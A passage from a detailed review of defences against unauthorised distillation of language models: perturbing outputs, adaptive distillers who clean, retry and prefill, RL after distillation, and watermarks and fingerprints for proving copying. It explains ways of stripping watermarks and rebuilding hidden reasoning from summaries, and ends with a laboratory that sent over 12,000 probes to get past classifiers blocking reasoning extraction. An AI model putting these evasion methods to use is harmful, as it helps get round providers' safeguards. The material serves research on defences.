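Hartman and colleagues designed their sentence deletions to be harder for a distiller to notice than the garbled words that ADS produces. They find the influential sentences by examining the teacher's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on at each point. Some heads repeatedly focus on the same few sentences, even from far away, and a sentence scores highly if these heads focus on it often. The method then removes up to a fixed number of sentences, starting with expressions of doubt. It leaves the problem statement and final answer intact, so the teacher's accuracy can't fall. Deleting random sentences hurt students less than deleting the sentences this method chose.

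The drop in students' scores varies by task. With the DeepSeek teacher, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 11.9% on MATH after training on traces with ten sentences deleted. It scored 7.9% after training on ADS traces, but ADS also cut the share of correct training traces from 56% to 37%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, deleting sentences had no effect on any student.

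Readers get less from a trace as more of it is deleted. A judge model rated MATH traces 4.62 out of 5 with no deletions, 4.05 with ten and 2.56 with thirty. GSM8K traces are shorter, so ten deletions lowered their rating further, from 4.89 to 3.12, and thirty left almost nothing worth reading.

Whether deletion is hard to notice depends on the measure. After ten deletions, a MATH trace was much closer to the original in wording and meaning than an ADS trace with a comparable quality rating. Distillers never see the original, so they can't make that comparison, but they can measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. Ten deletions raised perplexity by 46% and ADS raised it by 7%, so deletion is easier to spot by this measure, though ADS traces can be recognised by their repetition.

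Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on detectability. If each token depends only on the *m* tokens before it, and every token always has at least probability γ, then *k* separate deletions shift the distribution of the text by at most

$$D_{KL} \le k\, m \log(1/\gamma)$$

The bound grows in proportion to the number of deletions, regardless of their length. In practice, it is too loose to be reassuring. With ten deletions, a context of 1,000 tokens and γ of one in 100,000, the bound is about 115,000, but a divergence of even 10 would let a distiller tell the two kinds of text apart almost every time.

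*PART* (2025), an earlier and similar method, removes a trace's self-talk and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that led to it. Ma and colleagues judge that it preserves meaning better than ADS but offers little protection.

### Training the teacher to write differently

The remaining option is to build the defence into the teacher, so that the teacher needs no proxy or rewriter when customers use it. *DOGe* (2025) did this by retraining the teacher's final layer to stay accurate while moving its word choices away from those of proxy students. When Dao and colleagues reran it on GSM8K with the DeepSeek teacher and Llama student, some versions of the teacher fell to about 31% accuracy. The usable versions scored between 83% and 87%, but their students still scored between 55% and 57%, barely below the 57.5% of a student trained on the undefended teacher. A provider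 that wants to make the defence stronger or weaker has to train again.

Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters (CALA), the method that Dao and colleagues propose, leaves the teacher's weights alone and adds a small network, the adapter, on top. The adapter reads the teacher's internal state *h* and adds a correction *A(h)* to the scores $\tilde z$ from which the teacher chooses its next token:

$$z = \tilde z + \delta A(h)$$

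The provider can set δ anywhere from 0, which restores the original teacher, to 1.

The researchers train the adapter towards two goals. The first is to keep the text fluent by staying close to the teacher's own preferences among its 50 most likely tokens, and to the smoother predictions from its middle layers. The second is to spoil the text for training by imitating a proxy student that they have deliberately made slightly worse, much as ADS does. When the goals conflict, the training procedure gives more weight to spoiling the text, because the fluency goal would otherwise undo the defence.

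Dao and colleagues compared CALA with ADS at four strengths on GSM8K, averaging three runs. Another model scored fluency out of 100.

| Strength | ADS: teacher | ADS: student | ADS: fluency | CALA: teacher | CALA: student | CALA: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| Moderate | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94 |
| Strong | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
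| Strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |

CALA does somewhat better than ADS on accuracy and far better on fluency. The fluency gap is partly due to the marking scheme, which caps a trace's score at 24 points if it contains any non-English characters. CALA increases the time per batch by about a fifth, while ADS more than triples it.

At the strong setting, CALA removed about 10 of the 14 points the student had gained from distillation, or 70%. The teacher also lost about 10 points, so customers got nearly twice as many wrong answers, which few providers would accept in a product they sell for its accuracy.

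Readable text can still contain faulty reasoning. The researchers checked 100 traces from this setting by hand without knowing which method had produced them. They found the reasoning fully valid in 36 of 50 CALA traces and 31 of 50 ADS traces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the strongest setting, one CALA trace consisted of about a thousand blank lines followed by a wrong answer.

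Results are weaker on other tasks and with other students. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the strongest CALA setting lowered the teacher's score by 6.5 points and the student's by 4.2. On MATH, distillation raised the student only from 9.7% to 14.1%, so a defence had little improvement to prevent. A more capable student from the Qwen family learned well from badly degraded traces. It scored 67.7% on GSM8K, above the teacher's reduced score of 65.1%. ADS held the same student to 54.3%.

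### DistillGuard's nine settings

Most of the methods above use proxy students to find changes that make a trace less useful for training. For DistillGuard, Jiang tested cruder measures that a provider could apply to any finished answer: paraphrasing it, replacing some answers with deliberately wrong ones, removing the reasoning, or cutting the answer off at a fixed length. The training answers covered maths, programming and general requests. Jiang tested each student on MATH-500 (a sample of MATH), HumanEval+ (programming problems) and MT-Bench (conversations that a judge model scores out of 10). The last column below shows how much of its score the teacher lost, averaged over the three tests.

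| Defence | Student: maths | Student: code | Student: conversation | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3% |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 2% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 10% |
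| Reasoning stripped | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 5% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1% |

Only one of the 27 results (nine settings on three tests) shows a large effect, a drop in the student's maths score when the reasoning was stripped out. That setting also made the outputs worse for customers by far the most, probably in part because the stripping lost some final answers. In the other 26 results, the student kept at least 93% of its undefended score. Many of the small differences are probably noise, since the highest and lowest programming scores are eight problems apart out of 164.

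Replacing 30% of answers with wrong ones was an especially poor trade-off, because the teacher's own maths score fell by nearly a quarter and the student's by about 1 point. The student got steadily worse at conversation, but those scores deserve some caution because the judge was the same Qwen model that the students started from. Paraphrasing gave no protection and damaged customers' code, apparently because the paraphraser renamed variables and rearranged working programs.

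Jiang concludes that these defences are generally insufficient, but the experiment may make them look weaker than they are. The student was already a capable assistant before distillation, and Jiang compares it with a student trained on undefended outputs, not with the same model before training. If the teacher's answers improved the student only slightly, even a perfect defence would have had little improvement to prevent. Jiang also left out methods that change how the teacher chooses its words, so the results don't apply directly to ADS or CALA.

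## Experiments in which the distiller adapts

Most tests of output perturbation assume a passive distiller, who sends each prompt once and trains a student on every response. A real distiller who found stray Chinese characters or endless repetition in the traces would probably adapt. Allouah and colleagues trained an adaptive student that recovered 18 of the 23 points that a passive student lost to ADS, only by giving more weight to the useful traces.

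Libon and colleagues point to three examples from other fields: defences against images doctored to fool classifiers, alterations meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style, and protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). These defences held up against the fixed attacks their designers tried, but later researchers broke them with attacks designed to defeat them.

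### Saying what the distiller can do

Libon and colleagues, writing in June 2026, argue that "does this defence work?" has no answer until someone specifies the attacker. They describe an attacker by three things, written (*Q*, *D*, *P*):

- The query budget *Q* is the total number of requests the distiller can make.
- The data budget *D* is the number of different prompts the distiller has.
- The interface profile *P* describes what the API allows. It covers what customers can send besides the prompt, what the provider does to the output before releasing it (such as filtering or summarising), and whether customers get anything besides text, such as token probabilities.

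The experiments don't limit what distillers do on their own computers, because the provider can't stop it. The distiller can send some prompts again if *Q* is larger than *D*, but has to choose which prompts to send if *Q* is smaller.

In published tests, researchers have mostly set both *Q* and *D* to the size of whatever benchmark they used. Libon and colleagues see no particular justification for this, and there is none in live traffic, where Anthropic reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Interface profiles also change over time. Anthropic removed the option to write the opening words of the model's response starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek's API offers it.

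### Retrying against ADS

To show how much these assumptions matter, Libon and colleagues repeated the original ADS experiment with the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems. They focused on five strengths of the defence that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. At the stronger of these settings, the traces appeared to harm a passive student, which scored lower than before distillation.

The researchers first tested a distiller who made no extra requests and only cleaned up the obvious damage in the collected text. This raised the student above its starting score at all five strengths. Using another language model to pick out the damaged words worked better, and the student then lost roughly as much accuracy as the teacher did. Allouah and colleagues found much the same one-to-one relationship between student and teacher losses with reweighting.

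They then let the distiller repeat requests that had produced wrong answers. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student almost fully recovered at the three lowest strengths of ADS. Retrying made hardly any difference when the teacher used ordinary sampling, so the improvement came from undoing ADS rather than from having more data to choose from.

Letting the distiller supply the start of each response added about 5 more points, and with enough requests the student almost fully recovered at all five strengths. ADS changes the teacher's output most easily where the next word is hard to predict, and a fixed opening makes later words more predictable. A provider can prevent this by removing the option, as Anthropic did, but it can't prevent the cleaning, and retries are hard to forbid because honest customers need them too.

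Libon and colleagues turn that last point into a rule for choosing *Q*, which they call the matched-utility budget. A defence that spoils answers forces customers to ask again, so a fair test should let the distiller retry as often as a customer would:

$$Q = D \times \mathbb{E}[N]$$

*N* is the number of attempts a customer needs to get a correct answer, and the formula uses its average over all the prompts. Suppose the defended teacher had a 70% chance of solving any problem on any attempt. A customer would then need about 1.4 attempts on average (1/0.7), so a distiller with 5,231 prompts would be allowed about 7,500 requests. The real average would be higher, because some problems take many attempts. Strengthening the defence increases both the number of times a customer must retry and the number of requests the distiller is allowed.

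Under this budget the student came close to full recovery at the stronger settings, where doubling the requests had not been enough in general. That result was interpolated between the budgets the researchers tested, not measured separately. It may also be conservative, because their estimate of *N* leaves out problems the teacher failed to solve in 16 attempts.

The rule assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, but someone asking about a contract may believe a spoiled answer and never retry. The distiller in this experiment could check answers against GSM8K's answer key. On questions that are hard to check, retrying should help the distiller less, but customers would also be worse off because they couldn't tell when the defence had spoiled an answer.

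ADS did resist distillation at much stronger settings, where extra requests made almost no difference. At one of these settings, the teacher left a third of the problems unsolved even after 16 attempts at each, so customers would not have paid for it.

### Filtering and rewriting other defences

Dao and colleagues tested their own method, CALA, against a distiller who discarded the fifth of traces that were least likely according to a language model. Filtering helped the student most at CALA's strongest setting, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.2% to 44.6%. The same filter raised the ADS student's accuracy from 38.6% to 41.3%. At the two strongest settings, CALA protected better than ADS before filtering but worse afterwards. These figures come from single runs, and Dao and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing.

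Hartman and colleagues tested whether a distiller could recognise their sentence deletions, which doesn't settle whether one could defeat them.

Rewriting the traces gives conflicting results. Ma and colleagues ran their deliberately obscure traces through a weak paraphraser that works sentence by sentence, and students did even worse, apparently because it broke up the structure of the reasoning. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tried a stronger paraphraser against their own defence, which alters the teacher's internal activity so that it writes with digressions, false starts, jargon or rambling. On GSM8K, three of their four students lost between 9% and just over 11%. Paraphrasing didn't restore the losses, but students learned easily from traces that a general-purpose language model had rewritten in plain prose. Ngo and Chattopadhyay accept that their defence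 has "limited robustness" against a capable adaptive attacker.

The rewriting model had 14 billion parameters and the teacher 12 billion, so some of what the students learned may have come from the rewriter. A distiller targeting a much stronger commercial model would have no rewriter of comparable ability. Still, the rewriter removed jargon, among other styles, so it is doubtful that the defence of Ma and colleagues would withstand rewriting.

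Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found a weakness that a distiller can exploit without rewriting the answers. They intend their defence only for accounts that the provider has flagged. When half or fewer of the training answers were altered, students did about as well as with none altered, and they did markedly worse only when three-quarters were. A distiller who gets half of its answers through unflagged accounts may therefore lose very little.

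### Adding reinforcement learning

All these experiments stop once the student has trained on the teacher's text, but AI companies usually continue training with RL. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues asked whether the damage from a defence would persist after RL.

They first compared RL with distillation on eight base models of up to 8 billion parameters, using the same maths questions for both. RL alone beat distillation alone on seven of them. On the five models small enough to try both in sequence, distillation followed by RL did best. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 19.8% on three maths tests after distillation, 24.3% after RL and 30.5% after both. The three Qwen models gained much less from the combination, between 0.5 and 1.3 points over RL alone.

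The explanation that Javaheri and colleagues offer starts from what each kind of training penalises. Let *p_T* be the teacher's distribution over responses and *p_S* the student's. Distillation reduces

$$D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

which is large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher would write. The student therefore spreads its probability widely, over mistakes as well as over solutions it would never have tried. RL with a small bonus for variety instead reduces

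$$D_{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *β* is the weight on variety. This penalises the student for wrong answers but hardly at all for missing some of the right ones, so the student concentrates on what already works.

RL can't reward a solution that the student never produces. Distillation helps by letting the student solve more problems at least once in many attempts, and RL then makes those occasional successes reliable. A defence that only makes the student less reliable may therefore achieve little. To be effective, a defence would have to prevent the student from solving additional problems even occasionally.

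Javaheri and colleagues tested this with ADS on a Qwen student with half a billion parameters. They applied ADS at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and they consider even the 10% loss too large for a commercial product. The scores below are averages over three maths tests.

| Training data | Student before RL | Student after RL |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% |
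| Undefended traces | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| ADS, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| ADS, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| ADS, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

After RL, the 3- and 7-point deficits at the two weaker strengths disappeared, and the 25-point deficit at the highest strength shrank to 6 points.

This is weaker evidence against ADS than it looks, because the student reached 40.3% with RL and no distillation. Undefended traces added only 0.3 points, so there was almost no gain for a defence to prevent. Undefended traces helped slightly more on the two harder tests, but the weaker ADS settings reduced that gain on only one of them. On Minerva, RL alone gave 36.9%, and distilling first gave between 39.2% and 39.4% whether the traces were undefended or came from either of the weaker ADS settings. On MATH-500, undefended traces raised the score from 35.4% to 36.8%, but traces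 from the weaker ADS settings gave only 35.4% and 35.8%.

A replication with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model had the opposite result. After RL, the student averaged 27.9% with undefended traces, 22.3% when ADS had reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, and 21.4% when it had reduced it by 30%. The gaps grew from 1.4 and 4.5 points before RL to 5.6 and 6.5 points after it. Javaheri and colleagues say that the student may have had a worse teacher, but they acknowledge that ADS can sometimes be effective. Llama also benefits more from distillation than the other student, so it is the better test of whether a defence can remove that benefit. The title of their paper says that defences "easily break" after RL, but the evidence for ADS is one case in which the damage to the student vanished and one in which it grew.

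### Rebuilding reasoning from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues make a stronger case against reasoning summaries as a defence. They had a weak open-weight model expand a teacher's summaries and final answers into full-length reasoning, then trained the student on the result.

They started with an open-weight teacher so they could compare the expanded summaries with the real traces. Immediately after distillation, the Llama student trained on expanded summaries averaged 14.9%, compared with 19.8% for the one trained on real traces. After RL, both versions scored about 22% on the two harder tests, while RL without distillation reached 16%. On GSM8K, however, the student trained on expanded summaries scored 36.7%, below the 48.7% from real traces and the 40.7% from RL alone. A second round of distillation and RL closed that gap, but a gap of about 2 points appeared on the harder tests.

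The researchers then used the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 return to customers. They also had the hidden traces for Claude and GPT, obtained through a vulnerability they disclosed to the providers. After RL, students trained on expanded summaries performed about as well on hard problems as those trained on the hidden traces. The researchers made no such comparison for Gemini because Google had already fixed the vulnerability.

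In one control experiment, traces that the weak model wrote without seeing any summaries gave no benefit after RL, so the useful information was in the summaries. In a second, training directly on the open-weight teacher's summaries, without expanding them, gave an improvement that disappeared after RL. A provider that tested only that simple approach could reasonably conclude that its summaries were safe. Anthropic's own tests also relied on fine-tuning, and according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company described the defence as "not yet highly robust" to deliberate bypass.

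All the positive results come from one student model. Qwen students had the same scores after RL whether they had first trained on full traces, expanded summaries or nothing, possibly because RL improves those models so readily that the effect of earlier training is hard to see. Two other small models were too weak to use.

### What carries over to large laboratories

The RL experiments on defences used only students with at most 3 billion parameters and only mathematics tasks, and none of the teachers was a provider's strongest model. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to train larger students with RL, and they avoided the strongest teachers partly for safety reasons.

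Some of the findings probably still apply to large laboratories. They can clean text and pay for retries at least as easily as a university group can, and they would normally run RL even without distilling. DeepSeek alternated supervised training with RL when it built R1. Anthropic says that distillers have used Claude's outputs to train models directly and to create tens of thousands of tasks for RL. A provider that tests a defence on a passive student, without then training that student with RL, is therefore not testing it against the kind of distiller it worries about most.

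The experiments don't show that a large laboratory could copy a leading model from its summaries. The Llama student gained about as much from expanded summaries as from full traces, but it still solved only about a fifth of the harder problems. A stronger student might gain less, because it can already find more solutions through its own RL, or more, because it could reconstruct the missing reasoning better. Nobody has tested this at the scale of a large laboratory.

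Mathematics also suits the distiller unusually well because a program can check every answer, which makes it easy to decide what to retry and to reward the student in RL. Programs can often check code too, but much of what customers pay for, such as legal analysis or a long research report, can't be checked this way. Javaheri and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to long programming tasks, where models release a lot of intermediate text, but they haven't tried it.

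Retries that double the number of requests a distiller sends also roughly double its bill and give the provider more activity to notice. Libon and colleagues suggest basing the budgets in a test on what a distiller could afford compared with its next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. Twice the API bill may still be cheap for a company that would otherwise spend far more on its own research.

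## Experiments that mark outputs so that copying can be proved

A provider that can't stop a distiller from training a student may still want to prove that it happened. Watermarks can help if the provider can detect them in the student's answers. Researchers designed watermarks to identify text written by AI, and later found that students inherit them.

### The green list and its test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that most later work builds on. Before the model writes a token, software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount. If the key makes "large" green and "big" red after the word "a", the model will write "a large" more often than it otherwise would. The lists change with the previous word,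 so the model doesn't use "large" more often everywhere. Where only one continuation makes sense, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the model writes it whichever list it is on, so predictable text carries little of the mark.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, and green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, the test computes

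$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

This is the excess of green tokens, measured in standard deviations. Unmarked text scores above 4 about 3 times in 100,000.

The pattern is strong in the teacher's own text. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, passages of 200 tokens contained about 160 green ones, where chance would give 100. A student's text shows a much fainter version. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and 52% of the student's tokens are. In 100 tokens, that means 52 green ones and a *z* of only 0.4. In 10,000 tokens it means 5,200, and

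$$z = \frac{5{,}200 - 5{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{200}{50} = 4$$

The excess grows in proportion to the amount of text, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that amount. So a provider can detect even a very faint trace of the mark by collecting more of the student's text.

The test works only if each token is independent evidence. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a long article about Barack Obama will seem marked because it repeats that pair, so the test should count each combination only once.

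### Why students inherit the pattern

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that the mark passes from teacher to student. A student trained on text that overuses "a large" learns to overuse it too, without access to the key. It learns this separately for each context, because the list that follows "a" is unrelated to the list that follows "the". The mark is therefore strongest after words that were common in the training text.

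In the experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 instructions and answers marked with a green list, and an older Llama model was then trained on various mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table shows the smallest tested share of marked text that gave a p-value below 1 in 100,000. The p-value is the probability that a model never trained on marked text would score at least as high.

| What the provider can see of the student | Provider knows which outputs the distiller collected | Provider doesn't know |
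|---|---|---|
| Weights, and so the probability of every token | 1% | 5% |
| Text only | 1% | 10% |

Sander and colleagues consider the right-hand column more realistic, since a distiller can hide by using other people's accounts. The text-only test took about 1.5 million tokens of the student's writing, from roughly 10,000 questions. To avoid false accusations, it also needed rules against counting repeated material. Without them, students that had never seen the mark got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰.

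The watermark a student model inherits weakens quickly as the green lists depend on more preceding tokens, because each combination of tokens then appears less often in training. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a student inherited a strong mark when the green list depended on one preceding token. When the list depended on three, a million tokens of the student's text weren't enough to detect the mark.

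### Marking without changing the odds

Favouring green tokens can make the teacher worse. In a GSM8K test by Ma and colleagues, a green list cut the teacher's accuracy from 89% to 71%, although Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the effect on text quality as negligible.

Other watermarks leave the probability of each token unchanged and control only the random draw, much as LADS does for a different purpose. In one such scheme, the key and the preceding tokens produce a number *R* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token *v*. If the model gives *v* a probability *p*, the software picks the token with the largest value of

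$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose "large" has a probability of 70% and a random number *R* of 0.5, while "big" has a probability of 30% and an *R* of 0.9. The software raises each *R* to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability, which gives 0.37 for "large" and 0.70 for "big", and picks "big" because its result is higher. Over many contexts it still picks "large" 70% of the time, so a reader without the key sees nothing unusual. The test checks whether the chosen tokens have higher *R* values than expected by chance.

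In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) built a watermark on this scheme. With a single key, the same prompt would always get the same answer, so TextSeal switches between two keys at random. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, people saw no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text. The team also reports that student models inherit the mark.

### Newer tests for distilled students

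Three groups published stronger ways to identify a student in 2026, and each group changed a different part of the process.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, changed which tokens the teacher favours. Several of them had worked on ADS, and they again use a proxy student. Their reasoning is that a student gains little from a push towards a green token that it would almost never write. If the proxy gives a token *x* the probability *q(x)*, and gives all the green tokens together the probability *L*, the teacher's score for *x* changes in proportion to

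$$\Delta(x) = q(x)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is green}] - L\big)$$

where the bracketed 1 equals one for a green token and zero for a red one. With *L* at 0.4, a green token that the proxy rates at 30% gets a boost of 0.18, and one rated at 1% gets only 0.006. A red token rated at 50% loses 0.2. An ordinary green list would give both green tokens the same boost.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, also at Meta, kept the kind of watermark that preserves probabilities and changed the test. Their method generates teacher text under the real key and under many decoy keys that the provider never used. For each batch, it calculates how a small unmarked model's weights would shift if that model trained on the text. It does the same for the suspect's answers, and removes the directions that unmarked models have in common. If the suspect learned from the marked text, its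 shift should resemble the one for the real key more than the ones for the decoys. With *M* decoys, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{M + 1}$$

A p-value of 0.001 therefore requires at least 999 decoys. The provider has to generate teacher text for all of them, but can reuse it for every suspect.

Ma and colleagues marked the teacher's reasoning traces with a meaningless statement, such as "x137 = 666", instead of relying on word statistics. Their rewriting model hid the statement in 10% of the traces. A student trained on the traces should complete the equation when the provider types its first half.

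The table below shows the results for tests that use only the student's text. All the students trained on mathematics. In Xu and colleagues' rows, the student and the proxy came from different model families.

| Mark | Students detected | False alarms | Effect on the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, tested by Xu and colleagues | 24% | 0 of 100 | Accuracy of 66% |
| Antidistillation fingerprint | 55% | 0 of 100 | Accuracy of 67% |
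| Chang and colleagues, shortest context | 79% | 0.1% | Token probabilities unchanged |
| Chang and colleagues, longest context | 45% | 0.1% | Token probabilities unchanged |
| Hidden statement, 5 questions | 55% to 100% | 0% | Accuracy of 91%, with odd statements in some traces |
| Hidden statement, 20 questions | 99% to 100% | 0% to 2% | As above |

The fingerprint is better than the green list but still makes the teacher much less accurate. Ma and colleagues measured the same teacher at 89% accuracy without a mark, so customers would get about three times as many wrong answers with the fingerprint. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only requests that a provider already suspects, but the mark weakens as less of the student's data is marked. There were no false alarms among 100 unmarked students, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Their text-only test samples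 the student's next token after part of a teacher's answer, which seems to require an API that lets customers supply the beginning of a response, as DeepSeek's does.

Chang and colleagues' figures are more persuasive because they cover 1,200 student models and the test's design determines its false-alarm rate. On the same models, the older counting test detected only 29% with the shortest context and 1.3% with the longest. The new test still misses one in five even in the most favourable setting, so a negative result doesn't rule out copying.

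The hidden statement looks best in the table, partly because the methods competed on how few questions they needed. Under the same conditions, the green list detected neither of the two Llama students, but that test used only 20 answers, which contain far less text than the thousands that Sander and colleagues used. The "detected" and "false alarm" figures come from 100 rounds of questioning, so they show how results vary between rounds better than how they would vary between independently trained models. Customers would also find an irrelevant equation in one trace out of ten. The teacher's higher accuracy is again due to the rewriter.

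### Getting rid of a mark

A distiller who suspects a watermark can try to remove it from the training text or from the finished student. Pan and colleagues tested both approaches with a 9-billion-parameter teacher from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company where Pan was then an intern. The table shows the results for a green list that depended on one preceding token. A judge model scored the student's conversation out of 10.

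| Distiller's response | p-value in 30,000 tokens | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrase of the training text | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Paraphrase aimed at the watermark | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Correction applied to the finished student | 0.012 | 4.02 |

The student had scored 2.64 before distillation, so paraphrasing removed much of its gain. The correction did not reduce the student's performance in this test and reduced it by at most 5% in the others, so the correction is the most serious threat to the mark.

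The correction seems to have left some of the watermark in place, although Pan and colleagues call the removal thorough. The detection test's p-value fell from 0.099 in 10,000 tokens to 0.034 in 20,000 and 0.012 in 30,000, almost exactly as it would with a small, constant excess of green tokens. On that trend, a test of about 100,000 tokens would reach a *z* of 4. The correction therefore increases the number of tokens needed for detection but does not necessarily make detection impossible.

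Training on several teachers can also hide a mark, even if the distiller isn't trying to. When a student learned from two teachers whose keys produced opposite green lists, the p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 0.28. Opposite lists are an extreme case, but marks with randomly chosen keys also became harder to detect as the number of teachers increased, while the student's quality held steady. This matters because the American agencies accuse DeepSeek of using models from several companies.

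Ordinary further training is less effective at removing a mark. When Sander and colleagues trained a marked student again on text written by people, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. Chang and colleagues found that their mark survived RL and two common ways of compressing a model. RL can therefore repair some of the damage that output perturbation does to a student without removing a watermark. Continued training on unmarked text weakened Chang and colleagues' text-only test, but the mark remained easy to find in the student's weights.

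Ma and colleagues' hidden statements survived paraphrasing, crude filtering and a method built to remove statistical watermarks, and all three methods lowered the student's accuracy. The distillers in these tests didn't know what the statement was. Once a provider reveals it publicly to prove a case, other distillers can search their data for it, so the provider may be able to use each statement for only one accusation.

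None of these marks would expose every use of a teacher model. A distiller who uses the teacher only to grade answers gives the student no marked text to imitate. A distiller who uses another model to expand the teacher's reasoning summaries probably weakens a statistical mark too, because the student then trains mostly on the other model's wording.

### What a positive result proves

A mark doesn't prevent distillation, but Diao and colleagues note that it supports attribution and legal recourse. A positive test could also help a government justify trade restrictions. The risk of being caught might deter a company that sells to customers abroad and has a reputation to protect, but it should matter less to a distiller beyond the reach of the courts. Open-weight students are the easiest to test because anyone can read their probabilities, but people have already downloaded them by the time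 they are tested.

The test also addresses a narrower question than a court would. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a positive result rejects the hypothesis that the suspect model "has never been in contact with the watermark". This shows that marked text reached the model, but not who collected the text or whether they broke the provider's terms.

Marked text can end up in a student model's training data without deliberate copying. Customers publish chatbot answers on websites, and developers collect billions of web pages. DeepSeek gave this explanation for the OpenAI answers in its base model's training data. Sander and colleagues also mention people who are paid to write training examples and use ChatGPT to do it. A developer could also inherit a mark by training on another company's distilled model.

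It is hard to estimate how often this would cause a false accusation. In the experiments above, researchers trained students on text collected from a marked teacher, which usually made up a large share of the training data, while marked text may be a tiny share of a web crawl. But it could be a much larger share of the pages on a particular subject, such as worked solutions to maths problems, and sensitive tests are designed to detect small shares. A strong signal concentrated in one valuable skill would be better evidence of deliberate distillation than a weak signal spread across all skills.

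Someone could also frame an innocent developer or provider, since *DITTO* (2025) shows that a third party can imitate another model's watermark.

False alarms add up if a provider tests many models. A test might detect 45% of distilled models and have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A provider that used it on 10,000 models, 100 of them distilled, would correctly identify about 45 and wrongly accuse about 10. If the provider tested only models it already suspected, a smaller share of its accusations would be wrong.

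A provider could strengthen its case by using a separate key to mark the outputs it sends to accounts it suspects. If a student model showed traces of that key, ordinary web pages would be an unlikely source, because no other customers would have received text marked with it. The student's developer might still have bought the data from whoever ran the accounts, so the provider would need account records to show who requested the data.

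### Marks in commercial models

Some companies already watermark the text their models produce. Google uses a watermark called SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots, according to Pan and colleagues. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. They link growing interest in watermarks to new rules in Europe, where regulators want machine-detectable labels on AI-generated content.

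A watermark that a company adds to label its text could also serve as evidence of distillation, but neither paper reports that Google or Anthropic has used one this way, so it is unclear whether any provider does. These watermarks may also be too weak. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, student models clearly inherited the SynthID-Text watermark when it depended on one preceding token, but when it depended on two, the standard test found no sign of it in a million tokens. Chang and colleagues' test might do better, but their student models had at most 8.2 billion parameters and were trained on a single subject.

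## What providers and governments saw in live traffic

Companies that have publicly accused others of unauthorised distillation rely on account records, not on watermarks found in a student model. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described campaigns against their models, and three American security agencies named six Chinese companies. Outsiders can't inspect the traffic, but they can compare the accusations with one another and with model release dates.

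### From a suspicious request to a named company

A provider can start by checking the content of individual requests. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that sort requests into types, to catch attempts to make Claude write out its hidden reasoning. A distiller can find the gaps in such a filter by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

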